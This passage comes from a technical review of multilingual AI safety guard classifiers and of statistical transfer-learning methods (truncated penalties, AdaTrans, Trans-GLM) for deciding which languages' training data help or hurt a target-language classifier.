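| East and Southeast Asian | Hindi | 78.3 | 88.4 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Hindi and Chinese | 77.0 | 92.5 |

Training on both Hindi and Chinese raised the average over all six benchmarks by about 1.4 points, and Bansal and Mishra conclude that the two languages complement each other. But the overall average doesn't show that, at the threshold used, the combined classifier did worse than either single-language classifier in both groups where harmless prompts affect the score. It probably flags more prompts of every kind, harmful or not. A higher threshold might fix that, so the Hindi and Chinese data need not be in conflict.

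The experiment is also the only evidence for the clustering. Each classifier outperformed the other on its own group, by about a point on the benchmarks with harmless prompts. Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 random ones, or with English alone, so it is unknown how much the careful choice of languages contributed.

CREST also did poorly on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about particular cultures, which Bansal and Mishra did not translate from a general benchmark. Its F1 was 56.8, so by the formula above it caught only 40 percent of the questions. The smaller version of CREST caught 53 percent.

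### Data quality and data volume

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and 430,000 are real chatbot conversations in many languages, labelled by GPT-4o. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used fewer examples, 386,661 in nine languages, but processed them more carefully.

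The researchers started from Aegis 2.0, as CREST did. One language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, such as jokes about an ethnic group, and another rewrote them in English for the target culture. Four models then voted on whether each rewritten example was harmful, and the researchers dropped it if the vote contradicted the original label. They translated the examples, then translated them back into English and dropped any that an English guard model now judged differently. Another model rated the quality of the translations.

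The final CultureGuard model averaged 84.2 over eight scores, 1.07 points (1.28 percent) higher than the 83.1 of PolyGuard-Qwen, the strongest version of PolyGuard. The source of the test data matters more than one would guess from the average.

| Test data | PolyGuard-Qwen | CultureGuard |
|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard's own test set (two scores) | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| PolyGuard's own test set (two scores) | 79.4 | 76.1 |
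| Four other benchmarks | 85.2 | 87.7 |

Each model scores higher than the other on its own developers' data, and CultureGuard also leads on the other four benchmarks. This is weak evidence that a carefully built dataset works better than a larger one, because the two models also have different base models and different English source data. The comparison covers only CultureGuard's nine languages, while PolyGuard was trained on eight more. PolyGuard has about 112,000 examples per language and CultureGuard about 43,000, a much smaller gap than in the totals. PolyGuard-Qwen was also one of the four voting models, so PolyGuard's data indirectly helped to select CultureGuard's.

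Joshi and colleagues' step-by-step comparisons are more informative. Plain translation gave an average score of 81.7, and cultural adaptation raised it by 1.1 points. The largest gain from adaptation was four points, on PolyGuard's test prompts. English gained almost as much there as the average language, even though the English prompts needed no cultural adaptation. More varied training examples may explain the gain better than cultural fit does.

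Adding synthetic jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards, contributed another 0.3 points, and a final round of quality filtering added 1.1. The filtering step comes closest to testing quality against volume, because it removes examples. Scores on the two developers' own test sets did not change on average, so the whole gain came from the four other benchmarks. Three of these seem to contain no harmless prompts outside English, because their published F1 and recall figures fit the formula above exactly. Filtering may therefore have made the model more accurate, or only more likely to flag prompts.

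To test the effect of data volume, Kumar and colleagues trained models on their translations alone, their real conversations alone, and both. Adding the conversations to the translations lowered F1 on PolyGuard's translated test prompts and replies by 0.9 to 2.2 points across all three model sizes. Adding the translations to the conversations had mixed effects on outside benchmarks made up of harmful texts. The share of texts detected fell from 86 to 77 percent for one of the two larger models and rose from 72 to 79 percent for the smallest. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The comparisons use the right baseline, the same model trained without the added source, but the sources are kinds of text rather than languages.

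### Nine points ahead on average, eleven behind in Hindi

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built two guard models that score a chatbot's reply as the chatbot writes it, so that an operator can cut the reply off partway. They trained one on 584,575 English replies and the other on 1,055,192 conversations in 17 languages, taken from PolyGuard's training data. They never merged the two datasets or tested either model on the other's benchmarks, so their results cannot show how multilingual data affected performance in English, or whether the English data might have helped in other languages.

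These results show that an average can hide large differences between languages. The multilingual model averaged 83.1 on PolyGuard's test replies, nine points above PolyGuard-Qwen. Joshi and colleagues had tested PolyGuard-Qwen on the same replies in nine of the languages, so the two models can be roughly compared by language.

| Language | HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual | PolyGuard-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
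| Average over 17 languages | 83.1 | 74.1 |
| Spanish | 88.4 | 71.2 |
| English | 87.1 | 77.7 |
| Arabic | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Thai | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Hindi | 64.2 | 74.9 |

In Hindi, HaloGuard missed 22 percent of the harmful replies and flagged 13 percent of the harmless ones. In English, both rates were below 5 percent. Negative transfer may not be the cause. HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters, compared with seven billion for PolyGuard-Qwen, and a small model trained only on Hindi might have done even worse. The average score also somewhat overstates HaloGuard's performance, because Lenin and colleagues generated extra training examples from the model's mistakes on this benchmark, though the test texts themselves were not in PolyGuard's training data. Adding these examples and the averaging described below together raised the average score from 64.9 to 83.1.

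A clear case of negative transfer occurred within English. The first English model averaged 72.8 over six benchmarks and often judged the user's question instead of the chatbot's answer. To correct this, the researchers wrote pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same question. When they added an early version of these examples to the original data and retrained, the average fell to 70.7. They had more success when they fine-tuned a copy of the first model on the new examples alone and averaged its parameters with those of the original. With the final set of 106,043 examples, this method raised the benchmark average to 83.6. The Mastodon servers also averaged parameters instead of merging data, but nobody there compared the two methods.

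### The missing target-only baseline

None of the four systems comes with a target-only baseline for all its languages.

CREST reports two partial comparisons. On Assamese, a classifier trained on translated Assamese data scored 84.7, and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. On Sindhi, the classifier trained on Sindhi scored 85.6, and the one trained on Hindi scored 86.1. Hindi is evidently a good substitute for both languages, at least on these benchmarks. The comparisons are partial because they use a classifier trained only on Hindi, and Bansal and Mishra do not report how the 13-language model did on either language.

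CultureGuard has something close to a baseline in English, an earlier Nvidia guard model trained from the same base model on the same English data. That model averaged 85.9 over the eight English scores, the same as CultureGuard's plain-translation version, so adding eight translated languages did not noticeably reduce English performance. But English is the language least likely to get worse, since the base model handles it best and its training data is original rather than translated. In the other eight languages, the English-only model did far worse than CultureGuard. This shows that multilingual data is better than English data alone, but beating a model trained on the target language, such as Thai, would be a much harder test.

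Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested each version on 17 languages. On their own test prompts, the average score rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. On PolyGuard's test replies, the average fell from 73.3 with four languages to 71.6 with six, then recovered to 73.2. They published only the averages. Adding a language to the training data probably raises that language's own score, so scores in other languages could have fallen even where the average stayed flat.

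Published evaluations compare PolyGuard and the multilingual HaloGuard with other guard models, which differ from them in size, base model and training data, so better scores are weak evidence that pooling languages helped.

The missing runs would take little compute. Training the multilingual HaloGuard on its million conversations took 6.9 hours on two GPUs. Training seventeen models, each on one language's share of the same data, would take about as long in total. Those runs would show whether training on the other sixteen languages raised or lowered the Hindi score, which is 64.2.

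### What translated labels leave out

Even without such a baseline, a developer might argue that translated data are safe to pool because every copy of a prompt carries the same label. Matching labels do remove open contradictions from the training set, which may be why adding languages did so little damage to CultureGuard's averages. Toraman and colleagues' tweets, which one group labelled under one set of guidelines, were also pooled without much harm.

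The labels are still judgments about English text. Kumar and colleagues had speakers of 16 languages judge 50 examples each, both in English and in translation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The majority verdicts on the original and the translation had an alpha of 0.94, so translation rarely changed whether people found a text harmful. Agreement among the annotators was much lower, at 0.46. All the prompts were originally in English, so the check does not measure how the annotators would judge what people in their own countries write. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish benchmark, identifies another weakness, which is that PolyGuard's developers automatically converted one scheme of risk categories into another.

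Human correction of machine translations does not necessarily make safety labels match local judgments. For *AfriGuard* (2026), annotators reviewed machine translations into African languages and revised them to match the English originals. If local speakers would judge a prompt differently, this kind of revision keeps the English judgment, and a test set made the same way counts that judgment as correct.

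Translation also produces text unlike much of what people type. Bangla speakers write in Bangla script, in Latin letters, in Bangla mixed with English and in regional dialects. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) trained a logistic regression on 1,664 prompts in six such forms. They compared it with two much larger and more complex multilingual guard models on 354 test prompts.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
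|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 55.2% | 13.3% |
| Nvidia Nemotron-SG-8B | 41.7% | 35.6% |

The Nvidia model flagged harmless prompts nearly as often as harmful ones, so it was close to useless here. The small classifier had an advantage because it was trained on prompts built the same way as the test prompts. It is also a different kind of model, so for both reasons it is not a target-only baseline for either guard model. The results still suggest that a small amount of data in the right forms can help more than broad language coverage.

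It is less clear that the script is to blame, because Hassan and Hossain report the multilingual models' results only for all six forms together, and the models may have struggled with standard Bangla too. Four of the forms are also rule-based alterations of the standard prompts and are tidier than real informal writing. The dialect prompts are real, but they come from a hate speech dataset, so they differ from the rest in subject as well as language. Even a classifier trained on Bangla can evidently fail many Bangla speakers. With BanglaVeilGuard screening prompts, three of the four chatbots tested refused 73 percent of the harmless dialect prompts, compared with 33 to 40 percent of those in standard Bangla.

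Adapting prompts to local culture may not help either, if the model barely connects the language with what it learned about safety in English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) translated harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each prompt to fit local ways of speaking. The researchers studied chatbots with seven to eight billion parameters rather than guard models, and mostly examined the chatbots' internal states rather than counting refusals.

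In English, the average internal state for harmful prompts differs from that for safe prompts by a vector $r_{\text{en}}$, which earlier research had linked to refusing. The same subtraction in another language gives a vector $r_{\ell}$. The share of the English signal that survives is

$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}\times 100.$$

For the literal translations it was below 10 percent in 11 of the 12 published combinations of chatbot and language, and negative in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27 percent. The localised prompts gave nearly the same results. On average, the chatbots assigned a probability of 1.05 percent to standard refusal phrases after a literal prompt and 1.15 percent after a localised one.

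Some of this is due to poor command of the languages, since the chatbots often repeated themselves, copied the prompt or switched to another language. But Mistral answered one harmful request in fluent Swahili, so comprehension is not the only problem. Oppong and colleagues also note that developers do not train models of this size for safety in African languages. Training a guard model on translated Hausa or Twi prompts might help it recognize harmful requests in those languages, even if the labels came from English. Researchers would need a Hausa-only or Twi-only baseline to tell whether adding a dozen other languages then helps or hurts.

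## A penalty that cuts off distant sources

A developer with labelled data in a dozen languages often cannot tell beforehand which will help a classifier for the target language. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Estimation and Dataset Selection for Transfer Learning in High Dimensions*, proposed a method that selects the useful datasets during training. Every dataset gets its own parameters, and a penalty pulls the sources' parameters towards the target's. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain distance, so a source whose parameters are that far from the target's no longer affects the target model.

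### The objective

Let dataset 0 be the target and datasets 1 to $K$ the sources. Dataset $k$ has $n_k$ examples and parameters $\theta_k$, and $N$ is the total number of examples. The method chooses all the parameters together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} L_k(Z_{k,i};\theta_k)+\lambda_P\sum_{k=0}^{K}n_kR(\theta_k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}n_k\lambda_k\min\{R(\theta_k-\theta_0),\tau\}\right].$$

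The first sum is the ordinary training loss. $L_k(Z_{k,i};\theta_k)$ is the loss on example $i$ of dataset $k$, and it depends only on that dataset's own parameters.

In the second sum, $R$ measures the size of a set of parameters, for instance by adding up their absolute values. This term keeps the parameters small, and if $R$ uses absolute values, it sets many of them to exactly zero. A dataset with fewer examples than parameters needs such a term for a stable fit. The constant $\lambda_P$ sets the term's strength.

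The third sum is the truncated penalty. It grows with the size of the contrast $\theta_k-\theta_0$ until that size reaches $\tau$, and then stays constant. $\lambda_k$ controls how strongly the penalty pulls the parameters of source $k$ and the target together, and $\tau$ sets the contrast size at which the pull stops.

The target's parameters $\theta_0$ appear in a source's terms only through this penalty. Inside the threshold, moving $\theta_0$ away from $\theta_k$ raises the penalty by $n_k\lambda_k$ per unit of distance. Outside it, a small move doesn't change the penalty, so the source's data have no effect on the estimate of $\theta_0$. The source's parameters are then also estimated from its own examples alone, which is why Li and colleagues apply the size penalty to every dataset.

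If $\lambda_k$ or $\tau$ is zero, the penalty vanishes and the method fits each dataset separately. If both grow without limit, the penalty forces all datasets to share the same parameters, which is blind pooling.

### The algorithm

The truncation makes the objective non-convex, which means it can have several local minima, solutions that no small change improves. Li and colleagues handle this by solving a series of convex problems:

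1. Fit each dataset separately and compute the contrasts.
2. Find the sources whose contrast has a size of $\tau$ or more. Replace their penalty with the constant $\tau$, which cuts them off for this round. For all other sources, use the penalty without truncation.
3. Solve the resulting problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one.
4. Recompute the contrasts and go back to step 2, until the objective stops falling.

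Step 3 is itself a loop. It updates each source's parameters while holding the target's fixed, then the target's parameters, then the contrasts. It shrinks the contrasts towards zero for sources that have not been cut off. A running correction ensures that the contrasts end up equal to the actual differences between the parameters.

The objective never rises between rounds, and Li and colleagues prove that the procedure stops after finitely many rounds. The dataset owners need to share only parameters, so they can keep their labelled examples private, as the Mastodon servers did.

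### A worked example

With one parameter per dataset, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the target has 100 measurements with variance 1, and their mean is 0, which is also the true value. Two sources have 400 measurements each, with means of 0.1 and 1.0. Without the size penalty and the factor $1/N$, the task is to minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}n_k(m_k-\theta_k)^2+\sum_{k=1}^{2}n_k\lambda\min(|\theta_k-\theta_0|,\tau),$$

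where $m_k$ is the mean of dataset $k$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\tau=0.3$. Blind pooling gives $(40+400)/900=0.489$.

The algorithm starts from the separate means. The source at 1.0 is more than 0.3 from the target, so it drops out, while the source at 0.1 stays in. Per unit of distance, moving the remaining source's parameter towards $\theta_0$ lowers the penalty by 0.5 and raises the fitting loss by $2|m_1-\theta_1|$, so the move reduces the total as long as the parameter is within 0.25 of the source's own mean. The two parameters therefore meet at the pooled mean of the target and this source, $40/500=0.08$. The other source is now 0.92 away and stays out, so the algorithm stops. Without truncation, the distant source would keep pulling with constant force, and the estimate would be 0.28.

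The error to compare with is the target mean's standard error of 0.1, even though that mean happens to be exactly right here. If the nearer source's true mean is 0.1, using that source gives a typical error of about 0.09. The gain is small because a gap of 0.1 is just below the break-even point of 0.112 for these sample sizes.

The penalty does worse when the second source is closer to the target. The table shows the estimate for different means of that source.

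| Mean of second source | Blind pooling | Truncated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 0.35 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.40 | 0.222 | 0.080 |
| 1.00 | 0.489 | 0.080 |

The penalty does not exclude a source at 0.25, and the resulting estimate of 0.156 is worse than the target-only standard error. A source at 0.35 drops out in the first round, but the nearer source then pulls the target's parameter to 0.08. This reduces the distance to 0.27, so the farther source returns. The damage is greatest just below 0.38, where the estimate reaches 0.213, and above 0.38 the source stays out.

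A lower threshold would keep more of these sources out. With $\tau=0.15$, the algorithm rejects the source at 0.25. But at these sample sizes, the difference between two sample means has a standard error of 0.112, so the first round would also reject a perfectly matched source in about 18 percent of samples. With $\tau=0.3$, it would do so in less than 1 percent of samples.

### What the theorem covers

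Li and colleagues compare their method with an oracle that knows which sources are informative and pools only those with the target. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- Every informative source has a contrast of at most $h$, and $h$ shrinks to zero as the informative datasets and the number of parameters grow.
- Every other source, fitted on its own, gives parameters more than $2\tau$ from the target's true ones.
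- The penalties are strong enough to outweigh both the sampling noise and $h$.

Under these conditions, the objective has a local minimum at which the target's parameters are exactly the oracle's.

The proof considers values of $\theta_0$ close to the truth. For an informative source, any gain in fit from having separate parameters is smaller than the penalty, so the best choice is $\theta_k=\theta_0$. A distant source is still more than $\tau$ away, since $\theta_0$ differs from the truth by much less than $\tau$. Its penalty is therefore constant, and its parameters are fitted to its own data alone. The remaining objective is the loss on the target and the informative sources with shared parameters, which is the objective the oracle minimizes.

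The theorem does not cover sources at intermediate distances. In the worked example, $2\tau$ is 0.6, so the source at 1.0 meets the second condition, but a source at 0.25 is neither close enough nor far enough away. Real datasets do not come in two well-separated groups, and the theorem gives a developer no way to check whether a particular collection does.

The theorem also shows only that a good local minimum exists. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops at a point satisfying the usual conditions for a minimum, but not that this point is the good minimum. The worked example has another local minimum at 0.8, where the penalty pulls the target toward the source at 1.0 and cuts off the nearer source. The objective is 140 there and 60.8 at 0.08. Starting from separate fits leads to the better solution here, but with a small target sample, the target's separate fit could by chance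 be closer to the wrong source.

Even the oracle can lose to the target-only baseline. For linear regression with $p$ parameters, $s$ of them non-zero, its squared error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{s\log p}{n_P}+sh^2,$$

where $n_P$ counts the examples in the target and the informative sources. The first part is noise and the second is bias. With target data alone, the error is of the order of $s\log p/n_0$. For pooling to pay off, $h$ has to be small compared with $\sqrt{\log p/n_0}$, which plays the same role as the break-even gap for a single mean.

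*Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models* (2026) also uses this shrinking threshold, calling a source informative only if its contrast becomes negligible compared with a bound that depends on the target sample size.

The result holds even when the sources' inputs are distributed differently from the target's, as posts about different topics would be. Earlier methods pooled the data first and then corrected the pooled estimate with target data, which could fail when the inputs differed. Li and colleagues show that it is enough to raise $\lambda_P$ by an amount proportional to $h$. In practice, this means choosing $\lambda_P$ by its performance on target data. In their hardest simulation of this kind, the oracle's error was 0.389 when they tuned it on the pooled data and 0.348 when they tuned it on the target data. Using the target data alone gave an error of 0.650.

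### Simulations and fine-tuning

After fitting, a developer can correct the result with the target data. This optional step adds an adjustment $\delta$ to the estimate $\hat\theta_0$ and chooses it to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_0}L_0(Z_{0,i};\hat\theta_0+\delta)+\lambda_dR(\delta).$$

A large $\lambda_d$ leaves the estimate nearly unchanged, and a small one lets the target data override it.

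Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear regressions with ten sources, five useful and five harmful. They varied whether the datasets had similar inputs and whether the sources differed from the target in a few coefficients or in many. The table shows the average distance over 100 repetitions between the estimated and true coefficients, in the easiest and hardest of the four settings. The arrows show the effect of fine-tuning.

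| Method | Similar inputs, few differences | Different inputs, many differences |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.738 | 0.788 |
| Blind pooling | 1.088 → 0.838 | 1.260 → 1.048 |
| Oracle pooling | 0.737 → 0.374 | 0.773 → 0.449 |
| Truncated penalty | 0.381 → 0.324 | 0.460 → 0.411 |

Blind pooling caused negative transfer in every setting, even after fine-tuning. The penalty kept at least 99 percent of the useful sources and rejected nearly all the harmful ones. But the two groups were easy to tell apart. In the settings with many differences, for example, the random differences were on average five times as large in the harmful sources. The simulations included no sources in between, so they do not test the case that the theorem leaves open.

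The penalty beat an oracle that was given the right sources because the researchers set one coefficient to 0.4 in the target and −0.4 in every source. Pooling has to use one value for all the datasets, whereas the penalty can let this coefficient differ and share the others. The algorithm evidently found a better solution than the one in the theorem, and Li and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

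The reversed coefficient also explains why fine-tuning helped so much. In simulations without the reversal, fine-tuning slightly increased the oracle's error, for instance from 0.322 to 0.332, because the correction mostly added noise.

The simulation closest to a safety classifier used logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. The target and four sources had 400 examples each, and two of the sources were useful. After fine-tuning, the error was 1.326 with the penalty, 1.473 with the target alone, 1.429 with blind pooling and 1.282 with the oracle. The penalty therefore reduced the target-only error by 10 percent, much less than in the linear case, where the error fell from 0.914 to 0.581. One reason may be that a yes-or-no label carries less information than a measured quantity. The penalty wrongly admitted a harmful source 6 percent of the time.

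### Film reviews and air pollution

The only text data in the experiments was a collection of IMDb film reviews. Li and colleagues predicted each review's rating, from 1 to 10, from the presence or absence of 993 common words. The reviews covered seven genres. Four genres with few reviews each took a turn as the target, with the other six as sources. The table shows the mean squared error on test reviews.

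| Target genre | Reviews | Target only | Blind pooling | Penalty | Penalty, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1,002 | 7.95 | 8.03 | 7.42 | 7.42 |
| Thriller | 655 | 11.24 | 8.35 | 7.39 | 8.06 |
| Sci-Fi | 223 | 11.43 | 7.78 | 7.09 | 7.09 |
| Romance | 193 | 8.37 | 5.67 | 5.75 | 6.09 |

The penalty beat the target-only baseline in all four genres. It also beat blind pooling in three, but lost narrowly in Romance, the genre with the fewest reviews. Fine-tuning never helped, and for Thriller and Romance it clearly hurt. Blind pooling caused negative transfer only for Action, which had the most target data, and the drop was about 1 percent. This was a mild test, since all the reviews came from one English-language website and the reviewers all used the same rating scale, with none using it in reverse.

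The other real dataset recorded air pollution in nine Chinese cities in January and February 2019. The model used one day's hourly readings of six pollutants to predict whether Beijing would have mild pollution the next day. It trained on the previous 31 days and made 28 forecasts. The penalty most often admitted data from Zhangjiakou, which is next to Beijing, and Shenzhen, which is on the south coast. Three other nearby cities were less useful, so distance was a poor predictor of a source's usefulness, as language family was in some of the transfer experiments.

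With the penalty, the AUC was 0.96. Pooling Beijing with just Zhangjiakou and Shenzhen gave 0.99, but Li and colleagues picked these two cities after seeing which ones the penalty had admitted during the same month. The difference also means little with only 28 forecasts.

### Penalties on single features

The truncated penalty treats each source as a whole. This can waste data, because the labels in two datasets may match for threats and slurs but differ for insults to individuals. *Feature-wise and Sample-wise Adaptive Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces F-AdaTrans, a method that chooses which coefficients to transfer from each source.

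It first fits every dataset separately to get rough estimates of the contrasts. It then penalises each coefficient's contrast with a weight based on its rough estimate. Small contrasts get the full weight, which pushes them to zero, so the source and the target share those coefficients. Large contrasts are not penalised. A source can thus contribute what it has in common with the target, even if some of its coefficients are completely wrong.

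He and colleagues also propose S-AdaTrans, which gives each source a single weight. The weight falls gradually to zero as the estimated contrast grows, without the sudden cut-off between 0.35 and 0.40 in the worked example.

They compared the two methods in simulations with 50 target examples, 500 features and four sources. Only eight features mattered for the target, and each source had the wrong coefficient for four of these. The table shows the squared error for different gaps between the wrong coefficients and the target's. Using the target data alone gave an error of 0.726.

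| Typical contrast | F-AdaTrans, 150 examples per source | F-AdaTrans, 450 | S-AdaTrans, 150 | S-AdaTrans, 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.071 | 0.198 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.662 | 0.126 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.015 | 1.079 | 0.113 |

F-AdaTrans performed worst at the intermediate contrast of 0.3, which was large enough to do damage but too small to detect reliably. Adding source data improved results in every other case but worsened them in this one. The theory behind the method predicts such a weakness. In that theory, the size at which a contrast becomes detectable depends on the target sample, so extra source data cannot solve the problem.

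S-AdaTrans caused negative transfer in one case, where its error was 1.079 against the baseline's 0.726. He et al. prove that, with the best possible weights, the order of its error is never worse than that of the target-only baseline. But those weights depend on the true sizes of the contrasts, which the method must estimate, and in this case the estimates were evidently not accurate enough.

The baseline was also easy to beat, because the target-only model had learned practically nothing from its 50 examples. The eight coefficients were all 0.3, so a model that set every coefficient to zero would have a squared error of 0.72.

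In a test on real data, He and colleagues predicted how the share prices of 455 large American companies recovered in 2020, using financial data from other industries as sources. Both versions of AdaTrans generally did better than the earlier transfer methods, some of which did worse than the target-only baseline in certain industries.

*Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (2026) penalises contrasts in models that predict several quantities at once. Its analysis points to a drawback of penalising each source separately. If two sources err in opposite directions, their errors can cancel in a pooled fit, but the penalty still counts both contrasts in full.

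### A penalty on the sources' weights

Comparing parameters is possible only if all the datasets use the same features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2-HGP*, avoid this requirement by penalising how much the target prediction relies on each source. They first model each source as a function $f_j$ of its own inputs, and then predict the target as

$$y(x)=\sum_j\rho_jf_j(x_j)+\delta(x)+\text{noise},$$

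where $x_j$ is the target input translated into the form that source $j$ uses, and $\delta$ covers whatever the sources cannot explain. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights $\rho_j$. If a weight falls to zero, that source no longer influences the prediction. Unlike the truncated penalty, this one keeps growing with the weight, so it also shrinks the weights of useful sources a little.

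In one simulation, the researchers built the target partly from the same mathematical terms as two of the three sources, so the ideal weights can be calculated as 0.67, 0.50 and 0. In the run they describe, R²-HGP learned 0.69, 0.48 and 0.00075. Over 30 runs with 15 target examples each, the target-only model had an average error of 0.635, and R²-HGP without either of its two penalties had an error of 0.602. The penalty on source weights alone reduced the error to 0.417. Adding the second penalty, which keeps the translation of inputs close to known physical relationships, reduced it to 0.342.

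When no source was harmful, the penalty made little difference. On the task of predicting how far a loaded beam bends, it reduced the error from 0.278 to 0.268. All the real data in the study came from engineering, and the datasets were tiny. The smallest had four target examples for training and five for testing.

For a safety classifier, the counterpart would be a weighted sum of the scores from separate classifiers, one for each source language. This would work even if the classifiers used different encoders.

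### How the penalty could work on a safety classifier

The following is an illustration, since a limited search of papers published since 2025 found no test of such a penalty on harmful content. Bokaei and colleagues came closest, but they chose their clusters from transfer scores and did not use a penalty.

Suppose a developer has hate speech data in fourteen languages and needs a classifier for Malay. A multilingual encoder turns each post $x$ into a list of 1,024 numbers, $\phi(x)$. The developer freezes the encoder, so its parameters do not change, and gives each language its own logistic layer. The layer for language $k$ estimates the probability that a post is hateful as

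$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k)}},$$

where $b_k$ is a constant. The usual classification loss takes the place of $L_k$, the penalty acts on $\theta_k-\theta_0$, and the developer deploys only the Malay layer. With fourteen languages there are about 14,000 parameters to fit, which is very few by current standards. Freezing the encoder also keeps the loss convex, as the theorem requires. The theorem would not apply to a network that the developer fine-tunes as a whole.

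Unlike retrieving similar texts, this approach can detect differences in labelling. If the annotators of one dataset marked personal insults as hateful and the Malay annotators did not, the two layers need different parameters, even when the posts are similar. If the difference is large enough, the penalty would cut the dataset off.

But it would then lose everything else in that dataset, including examples of crude hatred, which sometimes transferred even between clusters. A penalty on single features might keep those examples. It would work best if each feature had a separate meaning, such as the presence of a certain word, but the individual numbers from an encoder usually don't have separate meanings.

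Several other things could go wrong:

- **Few target labels.** With 100 Malay posts and 1,024 parameters per language, the estimated contrasts would be mostly noise. The developer would have to choose $\lambda_k$ and $\tau$ using the same few posts.
- **Equivalent parameters.** Many of an encoder's numbers are correlated, so two layers with quite different parameters can give nearly the same scores. The penalty might reject a good source for this reason.
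- **Different base rates.** One dataset may contain more hateful posts than another simply because of how its authors collected it. This mainly affects the constant $b_k$, so it makes sense to leave the constant out of the penalty.

A frozen encoder may also fail to represent the target language well enough. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested a simple classifier trained on the internal activations that English prompts produce in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The classifier worked almost as well in low-resource languages as in English when the harmless test prompts were ordinary requests. When they resembled harmful prompts, its AUC was still 0.96 to 0.99 in high-resource languages but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic. Another model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar pattern.

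The Amharic result has two possible explanations. The model may represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts differently in Amharic than in English, in which case a separate Amharic layer could learn it and the penalty could limit the influence of the English data. Or the model may barely represent the difference in Amharic at all, in which case no choice of sources would help. Training a layer on Amharic prompts alone would help distinguish between these explanations. The result also means that the labelled target data should include difficult harmless texts. With only easy ones, an English layer could seem to work well on Amharic, and the penalty would be unlikely to reject it.

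The fourteen hate speech datasets would make a good first test. Researchers could compare the penalty with own-language training, full pooling and the hand-picked clusters, using the same frozen encoder. For Persian and Malay, where full pooling hurt performance most, they could check whether the penalty keeps the languages that transferred well. They would need to choose $\lambda_k$ and $\tau$ without looking at the test posts, which were wrongly used to pick the original clusters.

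## Testing each source on held-out target labels

The truncated penalty screens sources by their parameters. A more direct test is to train a model with the source and check whether it does better or worse on held-out target examples. *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Tian and Feng, 2021) introduces Trans-GLM, a method based on this idea. Generalised linear models include linear and logistic regression, so Trans-GLM could train the final layer of a safety classifier on top of a frozen encoder.

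### How Trans-GLM screens sources

The method has six steps:

1. Split the labelled target examples at random into three equal folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit a target-only model on the other two.
3. For each source in turn, pool that source with the same two folds and fit another model.
4. Measure every model's loss on the fold set aside. The loss is high when a model gives the true label a low probability.
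5. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, then average each model's three losses.
6. Pool the sources that pass the threshold below with all the target data, fit one model, and correct it using the target data alone.

The correction in the last step is the same kind of adjustment as the fine-tuning that can follow the truncated penalty. Let $\hat L_0$ be the average loss of the target-only model and $\hat L_k$ the average loss with source $k$. Trans-GLM keeps source $k$ if

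$$\hat L_k-\hat L_0\le C_0\max(\hat\sigma,\,0.01),$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the target-only model's three losses. Tian and Feng set $C_0$ to 2 in their experiments.

This rule is lenient, because a source can raise the held-out loss and still pass. Suppose a developer has 100 labelled Malay posts, so that each fold has about 33, and the per-post loss has a standard deviation of 0.6. Then $\hat\sigma$ will be around 0.1, and a source that raises the loss by just under 0.2 will pass. That is a large increase, since a classifier that gives every post a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69.

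The threshold is also noisy, since $\hat\sigma$ comes from just three numbers. Much of $\hat\sigma$ reflects which fold happened to get the difficult posts. All the models are tested on the same posts, so this variation largely cancels out of the difference $\hat L_k-\hat L_0$. A threshold computed from the spread of the differences would probably be tighter.

### Conditions for correct detection

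Tian and Feng prove that Trans-GLM keeps exactly the informative sources with high probability, given enough data and a clear separation between good and bad sources. Suppose that $s$ of the $p$ features matter for the target, that there are $K$ sources, and that the harmful sources' models are about as simple as the target's. For logistic regression, the main conditions are then:

- The contrasts of the informative sources, measured by adding up absolute differences, are much smaller than $1/\sqrt{s}$.
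- Pooling the target with any other source moves the parameters by at least some constant amount, and this amount does not shrink as target labels accumulate.
- The number of target labels is large compared with $s\log K$.

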